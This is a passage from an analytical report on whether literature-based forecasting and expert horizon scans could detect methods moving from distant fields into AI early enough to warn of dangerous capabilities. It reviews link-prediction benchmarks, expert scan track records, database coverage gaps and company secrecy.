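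Sui and colleagues drew a map of power engineering that places related concepts close together. Of the 200 pairs that their model ranked highest in December 2025, 82 percent joined concepts from the same region of the map. They also give four examples of cross-region links that formed after the 2019 forecast. The model had ranked these between 1,551st and 3,996th out of two million, which is very good, but an analyst who stopped at 1,000 would have missed them all. All the regions belong to one branch of engineering, so even a link between two of them spans a much shorter distance than one from thermodynamics to image generation.

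A benchmark built to study links between disciplines might be expected to settle the question. Rezaee, Ziabakhsh and colleagues (2025), in *FOS*, assembled a network of 65,027 research fields from 19 broad domains, with links going back to 1827. To keep the computing manageable, they tested models only on art and business, which cover 3,238 of those fields. The results depended heavily on which pairs the models had to reject:

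| Pairs the model had to reject | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0.93 |
| Pairs that first appeared in the test period, but not in the year in question | 0.77 |
| Pairs that had appeared before, but not in the year in question | 0.64 |

None of these tests compares neighbouring fields with distant ones, and they don't mainly test links between ideas that had never been combined before. EdgeBank, a program that only remembers past links, scored 0.84 against random pairs, which would have been impossible if all the correct answers had been new. By Rezaee and colleagues' measure, only 11 percent of the links in the test years had never occurred in the training years.

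The networks with good forecasts thus mostly cover single fields, and results for the one that spans many fields are not broken down by distance. Someone could fill this gap by taking the full FOS network as it stood in 2014, keeping only pairs that had never appeared together, and reporting precision separately for pairs within a domain and pairs from different domains. They could also check how high the model ranked the pairs behind known transfers, such as nonequilibrium thermodynamics and image generation.

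### When a pair forms but does not matter

Some forecasts count as correct only because an automatic classifier apparently mistook the meaning of a word. The FOS model gave a high score to the pairing of "fake news" and "studio", and the 2025 paper that matched it was about detecting fake news in Kazakh and Russian with an annotation program called Label Studio. The model also predicted that "market intelligence" would be combined with "capital" in the architectural sense. One matching paper was about mergers in the US capital market, and another was about hotels in India's National Capital Region.

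Different names for the same idea cause a similar problem. For 83 percent of the top 200 pairs in the December 2025 power-engineering forecast, no paper had mentioned both ideas under their exact names. After Sui and colleagues merged spelling variants and synonyms, the share fell to 33 percent, and to 25 percent when they also counted longer names that contained the shorter ones.

Krenn and colleagues point out that predicting a new link between ideas does not predict how much impact it will have. Gu and Krenn report an AUC of 0.948 for predicting impact, but most of the pairs in their test never formed and so could not collect citations. A model can therefore do well on the test by recognizing which pairs will form. Their best single feature, a measure of shared neighbours, alone reached an AUC of 0.89.

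To isolate impact, Gu and Krenn ran a second test using only pairs that did form. The model had to separate pairs with at least 100 citations from those with five or fewer. Its AUC on later data fell to about 0.67, even though leaving out the pairs in between should have made the task easier. So the model can somewhat distinguish important combinations from trivial ones, but much less well than the headline figure suggests.

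*Bridging Concepts* (Yoon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that impact is even harder to predict for unfamiliar concepts. The study used papers from three conferences on data mining and information retrieval, and counted a new pair of concepts as high-impact if its papers received at least five citations within about two years. It measured performance by macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on high-impact pairs and on all others. On one conference, the study's own system scored 0.75 when trained on pairs from the same years as the test, but 0.64 when trained on earlier years, so that half of the test concepts were new to it. A rival system fell from 0.73 to 0.53, when guessing would score about 0.5. An idea from a distant field would be unfamiliar in the same way.

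More basically, the combinations these models predict may not be the ones a scanner wants. Shi and Evans, whose model also forecasts next year's combinations, found that papers with combinations the model had rated unlikely were more often hits. If that holds generally, the pairs at the top of a link-prediction list are the least likely to matter. Krenn and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest looking for pairs with extreme properties instead of the most probable ones, but a scanner who did so would lose much of the precision that makes the top of the list attractive.

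### What research leaders thought of the suggestions

Citations take years to accumulate, so Gu and Krenn also asked experts to rate ideas. For *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (2026), they had GPT-4 write project proposals for pairs of researchers at Germany's Max Planck Society. 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 proposals from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Some proposals started from a pair of concepts that the citation model predicted would be highly cited, some from a random pair, and some only from the titles of the researchers' papers.

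| Basis of the proposal | Average rating | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair with high predicted citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
| Random pair | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| Paper titles only | 2.41 | 26.2% |

Choosing pairs by predicted impact did not make the proposals more interesting and may have made them slightly less so. The citation model favoured concepts that were already highly cited, while the group leaders tended to prefer less prominent ones.

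Raters in Gu and Krenn's study also gave lower ratings to proposals that paired them with researchers in more distant fields. Those proposals were further from the raters' own work, so the study cannot separate a dislike of distant combinations from a preference for one's own subject. Either way, a panel of specialists might mark down the kind of idea a scanner is meant to find. The ratings measure how interesting the proposals seemed rather than how important they were, and nobody has yet carried out the projects to see which ones work.

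### Language models as forecasters

In 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave neuroscientists and language models two versions of a study's abstract, one of which had an altered result. The models picked the version with the real result 81 percent of the time on average, while the experts picked it 63 percent of the time.

In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether a model could predict which of two competing AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 for the task and gave it the ability to search for papers. It was right 77 percent of the time. On ideas about language processing, it scored 64 percent, compared with 49 percent for human experts. The general-purpose model o3, which did not have that training, did no better than guessing.

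A forecaster like this would be most useful after a scan has found a paper that brings a physics method into AI, to predict whether the method will work at scale. But both tests offered only two options, one of which was right. In the running example, where ten papers out of 10,000 lead to a dangerous capability, a model that classified 77 percent of both kinds correctly would catch about eight of the ten and wrongly flag about 2,300 others. Reading only the flagged papers would cut the reading by about three quarters, but only about one in 300 of them would lead to a dangerous capability.

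Gu and Krenn also tested whether models could predict the group leaders' ratings. They asked GPT-4o to compare proposals two at a time, given the titles of the rater's recent papers, and turned the results into a ranking. Its AUC for picking out proposals rated 4 or 5 was 0.67. A small neural network trained on the ratings reached only 0.63, but 49 percent of the proposals it ranked in the top five were rated 4 or 5, about twice the overall share. Either method could help prioritize a reading list.

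Testing the strongest current models on past discoveries is difficult because their training data probably includes those discoveries. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-4o partly because its training data ended before the papers it had to predict. When asked directly which pairs of concepts would have a high impact, it scored between 0.58 and 0.60 on macro-F1, and it did worse when also given the surrounding part of the concept network. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this is weak evidence about what the models of late 2026 could do. A fair test of the newer models would require recording their forecasts now and waiting for the results. Sui and colleagues are doing this with their own model, and have frozen its December 2025 forecast to score it against papers from 2026 and 2027.

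## How well have organised horizon scans performed?

Few organisations that scan for emerging issues freeze their forecasts and score them later, as Sui and colleagues are doing. In many scans, the organisers gather suggestions from experts and narrow them down to a short list of issues to watch, without making forecasts of that kind.

### How an expert scan works

The conservation scientist William Sutherland and his colleagues have listed emerging issues for global conservation every year since 2009. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the procedure:

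1. Over several months, about 25 experts look through papers, reports, websites and conferences. Each sends a facilitator short summaries of two to five issues that seem new, plausible and potentially important.
2. The facilitator circulates the summaries without names, and everyone scores them anonymously.
3. The highest-scoring issues, perhaps twice as many as the final list needs, go back to the group. Each expert looks for evidence for and against about five of them, usually on subjects outside their own expertise, in the hope that they will have fewer preconceptions.
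4. The group meets to discuss each issue, still without knowing who proposed it. They consider whether it is really new or an old issue under another name.
5. Everyone scores the issues again individually, and the top 15 make the list.

This is a version of the Delphi method, in which people give private judgements, hear each other's reasons and then revise their judgements. Wintle and colleagues report that it produces better forecasts and group judgements than ordinary meetings. With 25 experts, the first step yields between 50 and 125 suggestions, so 12 to 30 percent are kept.

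An issue can reach the list only if one of the 25 experts comes across it. Larivière and colleagues divided science into 554 subdisciplines. If each expert followed five of these, with no overlap, the panel would cover 125, or less than a quarter. Real panels cover fewer, because organisers invite people who know the subject, and those people tend to read the same journals. A panel on AI would probably consist mostly of AI researchers, and would notice an idea from statistical physics only if one of them also followed that field.

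Even if someone proposes the idea, the scoring can eliminate it. Suppose one expert sees why a physics method matters and gives it 9 out of 10, while the other 24 have never heard of it and give it 3. It averages 3.24 and ranks below a familiar issue that everyone rates at 5. The expert might persuade the others in discussion, but the first round of scoring comes before any discussion, so the idea may be dropped before the expert can argue for it.

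Wintle and colleagues have seen panels drift towards well-known issues even when the aim was to find new ones. They suggest chairing firmly, asking participants whether they have heard of each issue so that the group can drop familiar ones, inviting varied people, and putting out an open call for suggestions. For a scan of Antarctic science, researchers submitted about 1,000 questions online, and 75 representatives reduced them to 80. An open call brings in suggestions from more fields, but the panel still decides which ones to keep.

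### The first conservation scan after ten years

The most informative test of an expert scan is *Ten years on* (Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues, 2019), which revisited the 15 issues from the 2009 scan. It reviewed what had happened to each issue, counted the scientific and news articles that mentioned it before and after the scan, and used another Delphi-style exercise to score how its importance had changed.

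Five of the scan's 15 issues had become prominent and had widespread effects, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. The scan's precision was therefore 33 percent if only the first five count as successes, or 73 percent if the six with moderate effects count too. Fifteen issues are too few for a precise estimate. If similar scans have a fixed long-run success rate, five successes out of 15 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 15 to 58 percent.

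It is hard to say whether 33 percent is good without a comparison group, such as the suggestions that the panel rejected in 2009. If a third of those had also become prominent, the panel's scoring would have done no better than choosing at random. Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, so the scanners were partly assessing their own work.

The review did not count the issues that the scan missed, so nobody knows the scan's recall. Wintle and colleagues, who include Sutherland, acknowledge this gap and call for research on missed issues that later became important.

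A survey of conservation organisations gives better evidence that the panel was early. In 2010, 77 percent of the organisations had not heard of microplastics as an issue, 54 percent had not heard of synthetic meat and 31 percent had not heard of mobile sensing. Sutherland and colleagues report surveying 12 organisations, though the percentages fit 13 respondents better (10, 7 and 4 of 13). By 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen. However, marine scientists had been publishing on microplastics since at least 2004, so the panel noticed an existing development before most of its audience did. An equally good scan of AI might find a bridge paper a few years after publication, which would be soon enough for a transfer as slow as the one that led to diffusion models.

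Listing an issue does not guarantee that anyone will work on it. In *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, Jucker, Wintle and colleagues revisited a list of research questions that conservation scientists had drawn up in 2008. They found that relatively few reviews had covered some of the questions people still considered highly relevant. Wintle and colleagues say that no one has tested how effectively scans influence policy.

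### Permanent and automated systems

An annual panel could easily miss something that develops between meetings. In 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advised the federal government on science, published a design for "persistent forecasting" of disruptive technologies. The system would run continuously. It would draw on people of different ages, countries and languages, because the committee thought forecasts by small groups of established experts were biased. Analysts would watch for signposts, meaning events that suggest a disruption is getting closer. The design was a proposal, so it came with no accuracy figures.

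The following year, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, launched a programme called FUSE. It ran until 2017 and tried to detect emerging technologies two to five years ahead from papers and patents in English and Chinese. FUSE's founding manager, who co-wrote *A novel approach to predicting exceptional growth in research* (Klavans, Boyack and Murdick, 2020), recalls that the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to define and measure success.

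The FUSE teams ranked groups of documents and compared the rankings with expert opinion. They also ranked new technical terms and checked how often people later used them. Small numbers distorted the growth rates, since a topic that goes from two papers to four has doubled. The results also depended on the threshold the teams set for counting something as emerging, and information from the future sometimes leaked into the training data.

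FUSE eventually borrowed a standard from weather forecasting. By Klavans and colleagues' account, forecasters who predict a major storm three days ahead are right about one time in three, and they miss about half of the storms that come. Suppose that they predict 30 storms, ten of which arrive, and that another ten arrive without warning. Precision is 33 percent and recall is 50 percent. The critical success index combines the two:

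CSI = correct alarms / (correct alarms + false alarms + misses)

Here it is 10 / (10 + 20 + 10), or 25 percent, which became the target. Klavans and colleagues mention research advances from FUSE but give no overall figure for the accuracy of its forecasts.

Some other programmes use software to collect information and people to judge it. The International Biosecurity Intelligence System, which Wintle and colleagues describe, gathers news, research and social media posts about animal and plant diseases. Registered users promote the important items and demote the junk. The system once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected French one. Businesses closed by the disease turned out to be selling their equipment abroad, so Australia began decontaminating all used aquaculture equipment on arrival. The scan clearly changed policy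 in this case, but one success does not show how many of the system's alarms were false.

Newer AI tools can take over more of the collecting and summarising. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, still want people to set the goals and check the results, because early signals are ambiguous and chatbots make mistakes. In 2024 they asked Microsoft's Copilot for early signs of disease outbreaks, then for signs that a disease would spread further, and got nearly the same answer both times. Current models are much more capable, so that test is weak evidence of how much they could help with horizon scanning now.

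### Forecasting which topics will grow

Klavans and colleagues used FUSE's target to test their own forecasting method. They divided 39 million papers into about 92,000 research clusters, groups of papers linked by citations and usually centred on one problem. They tried to predict which clusters would grow exceptionally fast over the next three years.

They measured growth by a cluster's share of all the world's papers, starting from the year in which that share was highest:

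annual growth = (share in target year / share in peak year)^(1 / years between them) − 1

A cluster had to grow by more than 8 percent a year to count as exceptional. If its share peaked in the year of the forecast, it had to rise by 26 percent in three years. If its share peaked two years earlier, it had to end up 47 percent above that peak, so a cluster recovering from a dip could not easily qualify.

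The forecast combines four indicators: how recently the cluster peaked, how recent its papers are, whether its authors have started citing newer work, and how many of its papers appeared in 250 leading journals. The age of the papers has the largest weight. The table shows some results for 2014 forecasts, covering only clusters with at least 20 papers that year.

| Field | Clusters that grew exceptionally | Precision | Recall |
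|---|---|---|---|
| Computing technology | 5.3% | 42.9% | 64.5% |
| Applied physics | 5.7% | 45.9% | 68.3% |
| Medicine | 2.1% | 35.4% | 51.3% |
| Engineering | 5.6% | 33.9% | 50.3% |
| Sustainability | 3.7% | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Civics (such as law and economics) | 3.5% | 19.7% | 29.7% |

Six of the nine fields met the target. In computing, the flagged clusters were about eight times as likely to grow exceptionally as the average cluster, and eight of the ten highest-ranked clusters did so. They included software-defined networks and the internet of things.

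These results are probably too favourable. Klavans and colleagues set the number of alarms at 1.5 times the number of clusters that later grew exceptionally, which a real forecaster could not know. This also makes recall exactly 1.5 times precision, so the two columns give the same information. They chose the weights using outcomes for forecasts from 2013 and 2014, then tested the method on 2014. A newer map of science gave similar results, but its clusters had been formed partly from later citations. When they included clusters with fewer than 20 papers, neither map reached the 25 percent target in any year.

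That last limitation matters most for detecting transfers, since a new link between AI and a distant field starts with one paper. The older map could not form new clusters after 2012, so a topic that began in 2013 would not count as a miss. Klavans and colleagues also published forecasts for AI from 2018. Their top ten included generative adversarial networks, which already had 964 papers that year, and convolutional neural networks, which had 4,238. None of the ten labels refers to diffusion models, which produced high-quality images two years later.

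Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a version of this method in its Map of Science, a public database of research clusters. CSET's *Measuring AI RC Growth* reports forecasts of extreme growth for 4,187 clusters. In 597 of these, more than 10 percent of the papers were AI-related.

The forecasts were much worse than the original tests suggested. According to *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), only about 10 percent of the flagged clusters went on to grow that fast. In the data ETO used to develop a replacement model, slightly under 9 percent of all clusters did. If the share was similar while the old model was in use, its picks were barely better than choosing clusters at random. ETO does not explain the drop, but it may have happened partly because some clusters were small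 and partly because the number of flagged clusters was no longer conveniently chosen.

ETO has replaced the old formula with a neural network that uses 141 features, and reports large gains in predictive power. But it tested the network on clusters from the same years as the training data, 2015 to 2022. A boom that lifted many related clusters in those years would improve the network's test results without improving its forecasts for other periods. The network's forecasts from data up to 2025 cover 2026 to 2028, so it can't be properly tested until 2029.

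### Scans and forecasts about AI

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, publishes a scan of AI in the life sciences every six months. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scans* describes three sources for each scan: published research and technical reports, contributions from about 10 to 20 experts, and a working group's comments on the draft. NTI invites earlier participants back each time and adds new ones.

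The first scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* (Teran, 2026), drew on interviews and other exchanges with 21 experts in late 2025. It predicts developments over the next 6 to 18 months and 2 to 5 years. For example, it says that systems able to design, test and refine proteins in a continuous loop will "likely" emerge within 18 months, but gives no probability and no rule for deciding whether this has happened.

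In *A Critical Moment for AIxBio Safety and Security*, Teran compares the scan to a weather forecast. But weather forecasters give probabilities that anyone can check, often with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 95 percent scores 0.0025 and a forecast of 55 percent scores 0.2025. A forecast of "likely" could mean either probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

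In the spring scan, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), Teran reports that GPT-5 had designed and run 36,000 experiments in a closed loop with the company Ginkgo Bioworks. Teran also reports that automated laboratories could still handle only specific workflows and had not brought the transformation that some people expected. The prediction about continuous loops could therefore be marked correct or still undecided, depending on how strict the marker is. Teran concludes that the trajectory continues "largely as expected" without marking the predictions one by one, although it was too early for a final verdict on most of them.

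That scan covered developments up to early April 2026, and the experts described steady refinement of biological AI tools. A week later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and limited access to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. Teran added a section on "step-changes" before publication. The scan's subject was biology, so missing a jump in hacking is hardly a failure of its method, but it illustrates the danger of scanning one subject at a time. Teran warns that biological reasoning could improve just as suddenly.

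By contrast, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions specific enough to mark a year later. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, it counts 33 (48 percent) as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report marks its own predictions, and a success rate means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were. A prediction that companies will release new models, for example, is almost certain to be correct. Still, outsiders can read each prediction and dispute the verdict.

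Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to judge, and recently most have been too low. Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

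Todd's own forecasts predicted faster progress than most. In August 2025 or later, as a member of a forecasting panel, he predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd gave AI a 7 percent chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026.

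Other forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, almost exactly right. The median forecasts for several other benchmarks were also fairly close, but the forecast for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, was 20 percentage points too low. The largest error was therefore on a dangerous capability, which is uncomfortable, though one benchmark is not much evidence.

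Todd blames his early errors on doubting that the faster progress since 2024 would last, and on misreading how benchmark scores rise when progress is steady. Neither explanation involves an idea from a distant field. Forecasters can evidently misjudge existing trends even when they have a precise question and past scores to extrapolate from. Someone trying to anticipate a method borrowed from another field has neither, so I expect their errors to be larger.

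### Why success is hard to score

Many scans name topics without making claims about them. A topic such as "microplastics" can't be judged true or false, so Sutherland and colleagues had to decide ten years later what would count as the issue having emerged. Wintle and colleagues advise panels to judge issues by less subjective criteria than importance, such as the chance that an issue will pass some threshold within a given time. Writing down the threshold and date would also make a panel's list much easier to score later.

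Measuring recall requires a list of everything the scan should have found. Klavans and colleagues could calculate it because they started with a fixed set of clusters. For an expert scan, somebody who had not seen the panel's list would have to name the most important issues of the following decade, and people would disagree about the choices. With dangerous capabilities, there may also be too few cases to estimate recall reliably. If only two relevant transfers happened in ten years and a scan caught both, its recall would be 100 percent, but a scan with a 50 percent chance of catching each transfer would also catch both a quarter of the time.

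Warnings can also change what happens next. If used equipment never brings oyster herpes into Australia, decontamination may have worked or the danger may have been small. A published list may also prompt some of the research and news coverage that evaluators later count as proof that an issue emerged. The scan may have contributed to the rise in awareness of microplastics after 2009, but probably not much, since the subject attracted so much attention from other sources.

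A forecast of harm can look mistaken because people acted on it. If a warning leads companies to repair their software before a new model can attack it, for example, the attacks may never come. Forecasts of AI capabilities are less prone to this problem, because the repairs don't stop a developer from building the model, and an evaluator can still test whether it has the predicted ability.

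## What would a literature scan miss in AI?

Most of the evidence on novelty scores and citations comes from journal articles, especially in biomedicine. AI researchers publish much of their work outside journals, and the companies with the most capable models keep many of their methods secret. Findings about science in general may therefore not apply to AI, although some of these obstacles are much easier to overcome than others.

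### Conferences and preprints

In 2024, journals published about 124,000 AI papers, conferences published 62,000, and repositories such as the preprint server arXiv held another 63,000, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Journals accounted for about 47 percent of the total, which also includes books and other formats. A scan limited to journals would have missed the 2017 transformer paper and the 2015 diffusion model paper.

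Ke and colleagues left out conference papers and also ignored every reference to work outside journals. Those references made up only 10 percent of the total across science, but an AI paper that cites mainly conference papers and preprints could lose most of its references, leaving few pairs to score.

Including preprints creates a different problem for scores based on journals. If a program treats arXiv as one journal, a preprint on magnets and a preprint on language models count as coming from the same source, so a paper that cites both doesn't appear to combine different fields. A scanner would have to sort the preprints by subject first, or score concepts instead of journals.

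The obvious place to look for the missing papers is OpenAlex, a free database launched in 2022 that inherited much of its data from the database Ke and colleagues used. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, chose it partly because it covers conference proceedings considerably better than the main commercial databases, Web of Science and Scopus, but they excluded preprints, whose references are often incomplete. OpenAlex also covers leading journals well. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) found only 2.4 percent fewer computer science papers in OpenAlex than in Scopus.

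OpenAlex covers preprints less thoroughly. Miura (2025), a user of the database, calculated that it lacked about 24 percent of arXiv's computer science papers and 74 percent of its astrophysics papers, mostly from 2007 to 2021. These gaps would affect a test on past transfers more than a scan of new papers. Some of the missing preprints may be in the database as journal articles.

Recent papers are often missing simply because databases take time to add them. *MasterSet* (Ratul, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the search service Semantic Scholar with the official proceedings of four leading AI conferences. The service lacked 21,053 papers, at least 29 percent of the total by the conferences' own counts. It also returned 19,822 records that did not belong, such as workshop papers and duplicates. Much of the shortfall came from 2024 and 2025 and should shrink as the service catches up,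 but the newest papers are the most important ones for a scan to find.

The first paper to connect two fields is especially easy to miss. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which assembled collections of AI papers from several indexes, notes that every index lags on recent preprints. It found papers either through citations from other papers or by the subject an index had filed them under. Both methods would miss a new preprint that nobody has cited and that an index has filed under physics.

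### Missing references

A database can include a paper but omit the reference that makes it interesting. Borrego and Urbano (2025) found that 64 percent of the 271 million records in OpenAlex had no references and 40 percent had no abstract. These figures overstate the problem, because the records include library guides, datasets and other items that may never have had references. For 16.8 million recent publications that OpenAlex, Web of Science and Scopus all cover, OpenAlex held 586 million references, about 19 percent fewer than either of the other two.

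OpenAlex drops references to works it does not index, so the losses are not random. If they were, a paper with one physics reference would have about a 19 percent chance of losing it, and a paper with two would have about a 4 percent chance of losing both. In one article that Borrego and Urbano checked by hand, the database had kept five of nine references and lost three government publications and a book. A lost book could be the only sign of a borrowed method in the reference list.

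According to *Widespread reference missingness disparities in open scholarly metadata*, articles in lower-impact journals or from less prestigious institutions are more likely to have references missing from open metadata. Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles tend to appear in journals with lower impact factors, so a scan may lack references for the novel articles where it needs them most.

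The database also changes from month to month. Haupka (2026), in *Walden*, compared versions from September 2025 and February 2026, before and after a major update. For publications from 2018 to 2024, the number of records with a conference as their source fell by 42 percent. Haupka gives no reason, and the papers may just have been relabelled, but a program that looks for rare pairs could mistake that for a change in the science.

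Some of the changes are improvements. Haupka found 15 percent more references in journal articles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a major publisher of computing research. In February, Augustyn (2026) reported in *Topics missing from many works in latest snapshot* that about 27 percent of documents had no topic labels. A scanner could use these labels to measure the distance between fields. OpenAlex later announced in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had cleared a backlog of 17.9 million works awaiting topics and restored about three million recent abstracts.

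A scanner can avoid many of these problems by collecting AI papers directly. Ratul and colleagues downloaded 153,373 papers from the websites of 15 conferences and journals, and their software processed all but 55. Much of the coverage problem can therefore be solved with time and money, at least for published AI research. The scanner would still need a broad database to identify the other fields those papers cite.

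The full text also helps distinguish important references from passing ones. Ratul and colleagues asked a language model whether each paper had built directly on a cited work, compared its results with it, or used its data. The model's answers matched those of human experts 82 percent of the time. That is a modest improvement on always answering "no", which would be right about 75 percent of the time on a similar sample, because only about a quarter of references in the whole collection were important in this sense. Stronger models may do better, and even an imperfect label could help decide which papers to read first.

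### What companies publish

Even with better databases, a literature scan would miss work that nobody wrote up as a paper. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, and universities on their own produced one. Yet companies wrote only 11.5 percent of the 2024 AI papers with known institutional affiliations. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code.

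Start-ups publish especially little. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"; Xu, 2026) describes a study by John Ioannidis and colleagues of 317 private AI companies that had reached valuations above $1 billion. Over half had never led a paper or preprint, meaning that none of their staff had been first or corresponding author. Together, the companies led about one in 1,000 of the AI papers published in 2025. Only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers.

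Those counts exclude Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and they leave out technical reports and blog posts. Keller Jordan, for example, first described Muon in a blog post. Someone who read company websites and code repositories as well as papers would see more than these figures suggest.

However, the trend is towards less disclosure. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that the share of papers with industry funding had fallen by 14 percent since 2020. A falling share does not prove that companies publish fewer papers, because the conferences have grown. But companies may now hold back their most valuable results and publish work that resembles academic research.

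Technical reports are also becoming less dependable. Barnett could list 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described how they built them. Meta released Llama 4 without a technical report, according to Stanford (2025), and Google's report on Gemini 2.5 came late. Outside evaluators may not be able to supply the missing details, since Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). The companies were worried about trade secrets, and an unfamiliar training method would be a valuable trade secret.

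Secrecy limits recall no matter how good the scan is. Suppose ten transfers lead to dangerous capabilities and companies keep four of the bridges secret. A program that finds 80 percent of the six public bridges will catch about five of the ten transfers. Delayed publication can be nearly as bad. If a company in the earlier example had waited two years to publish the bridge, the warning would have shrunk from two and a half years to six months.

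The source research is much less likely to be secret, because physicists and psychologists publish for their own colleagues. Many bridges have been public too, including the ones for diffusion models and Muon. Academics and developers of open models still have good reasons to publish, so the literature should continue to reveal some transfers early. But a scan that finds none is a poor basis for concluding that none is under way.

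### Papers that lend methods to other fields

Even among published papers, a high novelty score may pick out work that applies AI methods to another field, whereas a scan for new AI capabilities should look for methods that come into AI from other fields. For example, a paper that uses image recognition to count cells joins AI to biology, but the method comes from AI.

Ding and colleagues provide a rough idea of the proportions. They studied 1.1 million publications from 2004 to 2024, of which about 700,000 used or developed AI. They measured novelty with Lee, Walsh and Wang's score and called a paper highly novel if it ranked in the top tenth of its field. They also sorted the AI papers by purpose:

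| Purpose of the paper | Share of AI papers | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Applies existing AI as a tool | 50% | 27% |
| Adapts AI to a particular subject | 41% | 17% |
| Develops AI methods | 9% | 15% |

By these figures, only about 6 percent of the highly novel AI papers developed AI methods, so someone who ranked all AI papers by this score would spend most of their time reading about applications. Excluding applications and adaptations would shorten the list by about 94 percent, a much larger reduction than most novelty scores offer.

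The filter would make some mistakes. Ding and colleagues sorted the papers automatically, so some would end up in the wrong group. The filter could also miss a real advance, since a researcher adapting an AI model to a physics problem might discover an improvement that works everywhere. Still, checking which way a method has travelled is probably one of the easiest ways to reduce false alarms.

### Citations, capability and danger

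Uzzi and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, Shi and Evans, and Xiang and colleagues did not measure whether papers with higher novelty scores led to larger improvements in AI performance.

Someone could test this directly on a small scale by calculating novelty scores for the papers that introduced Barnett's 36 innovations, measuring how much each innovation improves a model, and checking whether the two are related. Thirty-six cases would reveal only a strong relationship, and all of them are successes, so the test would also need ideas that developers tried and dropped.

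Highly cited papers and capable models seem increasingly to come from different places. Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but six from 2024, while their share of notable models continued to grow. The fall may be smaller than it looks. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, so the count of six must exclude some papers that companies wrote with others, and the list will change as citations accumulate. Still, someone who used citations to decide where to look would have focused increasingly on universities, while companies produced nearly all the notable models.

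Performance is an imperfect guide to danger as well. A better training method might help a model translate poetry, find software vulnerabilities, or both. Suppose a program could perfectly identify which of the 10,000 papers joining AI to a distant field would improve AI systems, and it flagged 200. If ten of those led to a dangerous capability, 95 percent of the flagged papers would be false alarms. The other 5 percent is 50 times the base rate of 0.1 percent, but somebody would still have to work out what each improvement could be used for.

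### Ideas that need scale

An idea from another field may look useless until someone tries it with enough computing power. In a hypothetical example, a standard method's error falls in proportion to *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is computation relative to a small test. A borrowed method's error is 1.2 times as large in the small test but falls faster, as *C*^(−0.07).

| Computation | Error of the borrowed method compared with the standard one |
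|---|---|
| 1 (small test) | 20% higher |
| 100 | 9% higher |
| 10,000 | About equal |
| 1,000,000 | 9% lower |

A researcher who ran only the small test would report a failure or, more likely, nothing. Nobody could tell from the paper's novelty or early citations that the method outperforms the alternatives at a larger scale.

This problem may be rare. Gundlach and colleagues found few changes whose benefits grew with scale, though the transformer was one of them. It is harder to say how often scale has delayed ideas from distant fields. Diffusion models took five years to produce good images, but they are not a clear example because the method also needed changes to its training and network.

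Running a method at several small sizes can give some warning. In the example, the borrowed method's disadvantage shrinks from 20 to 9 percent between the first two tests, and anyone who extended the two curves would predict the crossing. Real curves are noisier and sometimes bend. Few papers reporting a first attempt are likely to include such a comparison, but a scanner with a modest computing budget could run it for the most promising ones.

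A large company may already have more than 10,000 times the computing power of an academic with one graphics card. The wait between the small test and the crossing could therefore end as soon as someone at the company reads the paper. By comparison, the world's total AI computing capacity would take nearly eight years to grow 10,000-fold at its rate since 2022, which Stanford HAI puts at about 3.3-fold a year. A failed idea from years ago may deserve another look whenever such a company takes an interest in it.

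### AI systems that combine ideas

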